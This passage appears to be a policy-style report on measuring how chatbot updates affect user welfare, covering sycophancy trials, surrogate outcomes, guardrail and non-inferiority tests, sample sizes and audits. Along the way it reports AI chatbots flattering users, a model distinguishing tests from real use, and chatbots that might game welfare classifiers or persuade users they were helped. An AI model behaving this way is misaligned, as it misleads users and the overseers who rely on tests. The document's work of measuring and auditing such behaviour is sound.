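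In its research on personal guidance, Anthropic found half as much sycophancy in relationship advice from Claude Opus 4.7 as from Opus 4.6. It added that many questions remain about what good AI guidance is and how to measure it.

Companies follow up on users less often, though OpenAI and MIT measured loneliness and emotional dependence in their month-long trial. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a trial in which more than 300 college students prepared for exams with either ChatGPT's study mode or ordinary online sources. Students offered study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics but showed no clear difference in neuroscience. In March 2026, OpenAI and its partners were testing a wider set of measures, including memory, critical thinking and persistence, on nearly 20,000 Estonian students over several months. OpenAI presents this as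 research and does not mention using the results to approve new versions.

Google has also measured outcomes, in its trial of Gemini in Sierra Leone's schools and in Google DeepMind's five-day trial of relationship advice. Meta does not seem to have published a comparable trial.

### Good replies and good outcomes

Tests of a chatbot's replies are fast and can catch serious failures before users see them. But they measure welfare only indirectly, and a company can easily test for the wrong behavior.

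Nepal and colleagues had both transcripts and outcomes from the trial of career advice in which chatbot users ended with a weaker sense of purpose than people who answered a written survey. They classified all 17,930 conversation turns from two rounds of the study. The chatbot was instructed not to flatter people and to challenge them gently, but it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. Praise was not linked to any outcome, but the people who ended up with the most doubts about their careers were those whom the chatbot had pressed most often to make a decision.

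The researchers did not randomize how much the chatbot pressed people, and it may have pressed hesitant people more. But if the researchers are right about the cause, a company that tested this chatbot only for flattery would have found a real fault and could have fixed it without helping anyone.

Correcting one behavior can make another worse. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Anthropic also found that it could largely tell tests from real use by the model's internal activity. This difference has had a modest effect on the model's behavior so far, but it is a reason to check test results against real conversations.

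### Why a correlation is not enough

Companies can't wait a year to learn how each update affects people, so they need early measures that predict long-term effects. Medical researchers call these *surrogate outcomes*, and some have been badly misleading.

Heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose main results appeared in 1991, tested two of these drugs on 1,498 patients whose heartbeats had already improved with treatment. Of the 755 patients randomly assigned to stay on a drug, 63 died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 who got a placebo (3.5%). The drugs suppressed the irregular beats but caused deaths in another way.

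Ratings can mislead a company when a new version of its chatbot raises them for a different reason than before. In an invented example, users who rate a chatbot one point higher also score 0.2 points higher on how well they get along with their friends, because good advice improves both. The company then tests a more flattering version, which raises ratings by 0.5 points, so it predicts that friendships will improve by 0.1 points. Instead, they get worse by 0.3 points, because the advice is no better and the flattery makes users less considerate. The company could not have learned this from its existing users, however many it studied, because their ratings varied with the quality of the advice.

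In the UK AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice, people who followed the advice tended to feel better weeks later, but the advice itself brought no measurable lasting benefit.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard, under which a surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome that matters. A single rating is unlikely to meet it. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several quick measures instead. Applied to a chatbot, the method has three steps:

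1. In older data that contain both the quick measures and the slow outcome, estimate how the slow outcome depends on the quick measures and on what users were like at the start.
2. In the new experiment, use this estimate to predict each user's slow outcome from the quick measures.
3. Average the predictions in each arm and subtract one average from the other.

The economists tried the method on a job-training program in California. They could estimate the program's effect on employment over nine years using only employment in the first year and a half.

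Besides random assignment, the method requires that the change affect the slow outcome only through the quick measures, and that the relationship between the two be the same in the old data and the new experiment. Both assumptions are doubtful for chatbots. A new version might make people less patient with their partners without changing their ratings or mood, and no quick measure would detect this. Or it might become better at convincing people that it has helped them, which would make a high rating weaker evidence of actual benefit than it was in the old data.

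A company could check its index by occasionally running an experiment long enough to observe the slow outcome. It would need to do this for different kinds of changes to the chatbot, since an index that works when the chatbot is made more accurate may fail when the chatbot is made warmer.

### A launch decision

In the live-chat study by Cheng and colleagues, people discussed a conflict of their own with either an affirming or a disapproving chatbot. On seven-point scales, the affirming chatbot scored 0.46 points higher on quality and 0.61 higher on likelihood of returning, but its users were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship (95% interval −0.75 to −0.22). A company that decides by ratings would therefore replace the disapproving chatbot with the affirming one.

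A *guardrail metric* is a measure that blocks a launch if it worsens by more than a set margin. If the company used willingness to repair as a guardrail, with a margin of 0.2 points, it would not launch the update.

If the company blocks the update only when the experiment shows a statistically significant harm, a smaller experiment makes a launch more likely. With 80 people instead of 800, the same estimate of −0.49 would have an interval from about −1.33 to +0.35. The harm would not be significant, and the update would ship. It is safer to require that the whole interval lie above the margin, so that the company has to collect more data when a result is unclear. Drug researchers call this a *non-inferiority test*. With 800 people, the update fails this test for any margin smaller than 0.75 points.

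Choosing the margin means deciding how much harm to accept. Statistics can't settle that, but a company can translate the margin into numbers of people. In the live-chat study, the standard deviation for willingness to repair was about 1.9 points. Suppose that scores are bell-shaped and that people apologize if they score above the original average. A drop of 0.2 points would then stop about 4 in 100 people from apologizing, and the measured drop of 0.49 would stop about 10 in 100. With a million such conversations a week, the smaller drop would mean about 40,000 fewer apologies each week.

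The company could also set the margin as researchers often do in drug trials, where a new drug may lose at most half of the established drug's advantage over a placebo. If people who used the current chatbot were 0.3 points more willing to repair a relationship than people who used no chatbot, the margin would be 0.15 points. To use this method, the company would need to test a group without a chatbot.

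A guardrail that tracked only repair would also penalize a chatbot for correctly telling someone she had done nothing wrong. When independent readers agree about a conflict, the company could instead measure whether the chatbot moved people's judgments toward or away from the readers' verdict.

Guardrails can also keep the company from changing its product. Switching from the affirming chatbot to the disapproving one would raise willingness to repair by 0.49 points and lower the quality rating by 0.46. With strict guardrails on both measures, the company could not switch in either direction. To prevent this, it has to decide in advance how far ratings may fall for a given improvement in welfare.

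### How many users a test needs

For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*².

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 is for 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Detecting an effect of *d* = 0.2, the difference in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found, requires about 392 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.1 requires 1,568, because halving the effect quadruples the number. The formula also works for guardrails. With a margin of 0.1 standard deviations and 1,568 people per group, an update that makes no difference has an 80% chance of passing.

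These numbers count only people who complete the study. If 15.7% drop out, as in the chatbot groups of the three-week trial, the company needs to enroll 1,860 people per group for 1,568 to finish. If only 13% answer a survey, as in the hospital trial in Sichuan, it needs to invite about 12,100 per group. A company with hundreds of millions of users can easily do that, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't, and inviting more people does not correct for that difference.

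One reason to choose a small set of measures is that each additional guardrail makes a harmless update more likely to fail by chance. With five independent guardrails at 80% power, an update with no effect on any of them would pass all five 33% of the time. Raising this to 80% would require about 96% power for each guardrail, which would take roughly 2,700 people per group.

Companies need far larger samples to study rare harms, but they can sometimes find these harms in their records without a survey. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. To detect an increase of one-tenth, to 0.165%, a company would need about 1.1 million users per group. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough of the real cases. If half of the flagged users were false alarms, a real increase of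 one-tenth would raise the flagged share by only one-twentieth, and the company would need about four times as many users.

### Comparing the measures

The table compares seven possible welfare outcomes. The entries are rough judgments, and each depends on how carefully a company carries out the measurement.

| Measure | Validity | Delay | Cost | Privacy risk | How scores could improve without helping users |
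|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief accuracy | High for settled facts, low for opinions | Minutes to weeks | Low | Low for most topics | The chatbot teaches only what the quiz covers |
| Unaided performance | High for learning; irrelevant if the user only wants a job done | Hours to months | Medium | Low | The chatbot drills the tested material |
| Conduct after advice | High if independent judges agree on what was right | Days to weeks | High | High, since it involves other people | Users report what they think they should have done |
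| Satisfaction with other people | Medium, since much else affects it | Weeks | Medium | Medium | Hard to raise directly |
| Delayed endorsement or regret | Medium; misses harms that users never discover | Days to months | Low | Medium | The chatbot convinces users that its advice worked |
| Dependence | Medium; heavy use alone is not enough | Weeks to months | Medium | High | The chatbot avoids phrases that classifiers look for |
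| Mental health | High with established scales, but averages hide rare crises | Weeks to months | High | High | The unhappiest users leave before the follow-up |

Delayed endorsement is the most practical addition to what companies already do, since they could ask people a week later whether they are glad they took the advice. In the shopping experiment, two assistants received nearly equal ratings at first but clearly different ratings later. However, advice about a quarrel is harder to judge in hindsight than a television purchase.

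Users' conduct is closer to what matters but harder to observe. To find out whether a user apologized to a friend, a company can ask the user, who may misremember, or the friend, who never agreed to take part. Researchers could study conduct in a small sample with both people's consent, but it is poorly suited to routine monitoring.

Conversation records are a relatively cheap way to track outcomes. But the privacy risk is high if a company uses them to classify people's emotional state without asking them. A chatbot trained on the classifier's output may also learn to avoid the wording the classifier detects, while users rely on the chatbot as much as before.

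### A small set for each kind of use

No single measure suits every conversation. The choice of measures below is a judgment based on the evidence, and no company seems to have tested whether tracking them leaves users better off.

| Use | Main welfare outcome | Guardrail metric |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and news | Belief accuracy after a week | Confidence in false beliefs |
| Learning | Performance without AI after several weeks | Persistence with difficult problems |
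| Work | Independently checked quality and time taken | Errors that users failed to notice |
| Personal advice | Delayed endorsement or regret | Satisfaction with other people |
| Companionship | Loneliness after one to three months | Dependence that disrupts sleep, work or friendships |

The case for tracking an outcome is strongest for learning. A test without AI is easy to give, and in the math trial it revealed a loss that neither practice grades nor the students' own impressions had shown. Accuracy about facts and news is also easy to measure, though a laboratory would have to choose questions on which informed people of different political views agree.

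The evidence for the other measures is weaker. Satisfaction with other people is on the list because of one small, exploratory result in the three-week trial. Loneliness seems worth tracking for companionship, since it fell after single conversations but rose in the large French trial. Laboratories should define dependence as trouble in the rest of a person's life, which the "decoupled dependency" in Kirk and colleagues' trial did not require.

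Mental health is missing from the table because most conversations are unlikely to affect it measurably. Companies should still track it in their heaviest users and search their records for crises, regardless of why those users started using the chatbot.

A company also needs *long-run holdout groups*, small random groups of users who keep an older version for months while everyone else gets the updates. An experiment on each update compares it only with the previous version, so small harms can accumulate unnoticed. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Five updates that each lowered social satisfaction by 0.05 standard deviations would each be within a margin of 0.1, but would lower it by 0.25 in total. Comparing the holdout group with everyone else would measure that total.

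Users in a holdout group should still get urgent safety fixes, even though the fixes make the comparison less clean. They may also use other chatbots, or notice that their version is out of date and leave. A holdout group shows only whether the new versions are better than the old one. To learn whether people would be better off without the chatbot, a company would have to pay some volunteers to stop using it for a few weeks, as Zhao and colleagues asked ChatGPT users to do.

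### What users choose

A company that follows these measures may withhold a chatbot that most of its users prefer. Ibrahim and colleagues found that most participants preferred a flattering chatbot, and that this preference did not vary significantly with the topic. Adults may decide they would rather have comfort than criticism. Philosophers disagree about what is good for a person, so it is fair to ask why a technology company should decide.

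*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models people with inconsistent preferences, who impulsively want the next item now but on reflection care whether it was worth the time. A platform's operators see only what people do, so they can misread users even when they sincerely want to please them.

Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot in the evening. On reflection, she values each of the first 10 exchanges at 1 point, and each later one sets her back 1 point in lost sleep. With the current version, she stops after 10 exchanges and is 10 points better off. The company tries two updates. One gives better advice, so that 15 exchanges are worth having, and she stops after 15 with 15 points. The other ends every reply with a tempting question, and she stops after 25 with −5 points (10 gained and 15 lost). Both updates increase use, and the worse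 one increases it more. In the economists' model, too, welfare can rise or fall when a platform increases engagement, depending on how it does so.

The model shows only that choices can mislead. Someone who picks a flattering chatbot after three turns may be acting on impulse, or she may know what she wants. A company can find out more by asking at a different time. ChatGPT's reminders to take a break let people end a long session or keep chatting, but they appear mid-conversation, when the impulse to continue is probably strong. OpenAI could instead ask people the next morning how long they want their sessions to be, and let them set a limit.

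A company can also make a franker style the default and let users choose a more supportive one, with a plain description of what the trials found. If people still want the supportive style after some weeks of use, knowing that it may make their friends seem a little less satisfying, the company has much less reason to refuse. The company would then use the welfare measures to set the default, which matters because many people never change their settings. It has to choose some default, and choosing one based on first impressions also favors some of a user's wishes over others.

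User choice is a weaker justification for a chatbot's behavior when that behavior harms other people. A friend who does not get an apology, for example, had no say in which chatbot the user picked. User control also doesn't help people who are losing touch with reality, since they may be the most eager to choose a chatbot that agrees with them. For these cases, a company needs limits that users cannot switch off.

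### Outside audits

A company that measures welfare may still ignore an inconvenient result. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will reduce sycophancy, because users reward it. They suggest that regulators could require a behavioral audit before a model's release. An auditor would give the model a standard set of requests for advice and measure how often it endorses the user's actions, as the researchers did with 11 models.

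Such an audit is cheap and does not require access to private conversations. But it covers only the chatbot's replies, and a company could train its model on similar requests. Auditors would need to keep some of their prompts secret and replace them regularly. They should also include cases in which the user deserves support, or companies could pass by making their chatbots disagree with everyone.

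An audit of outcomes would require more cooperation. With users' consent, outside researchers could run the follow-up surveys and receive only the answers and a code for the chatbot version each person used. This would keep the conversations private and prevent the company from choosing which results to publish. OpenAI already works with researchers at the University of Tartu and Stanford to measure how students fare, although it helped design the measures.

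Preregistration would make it easier to check whether companies keep promises such as OpenAI's commitment to block launches over bad behavior. Before an experiment, the company would deposit its measures, margins and decision rule with an outside body, which would publish them along with the results after a fixed delay. The company could still launch an update that failed, but it would have to explain its decision. Because preregistration is expensive, regulators could reasonably limit the requirement to chatbots with many millions of users, where even a small average harm affects a large number of people.
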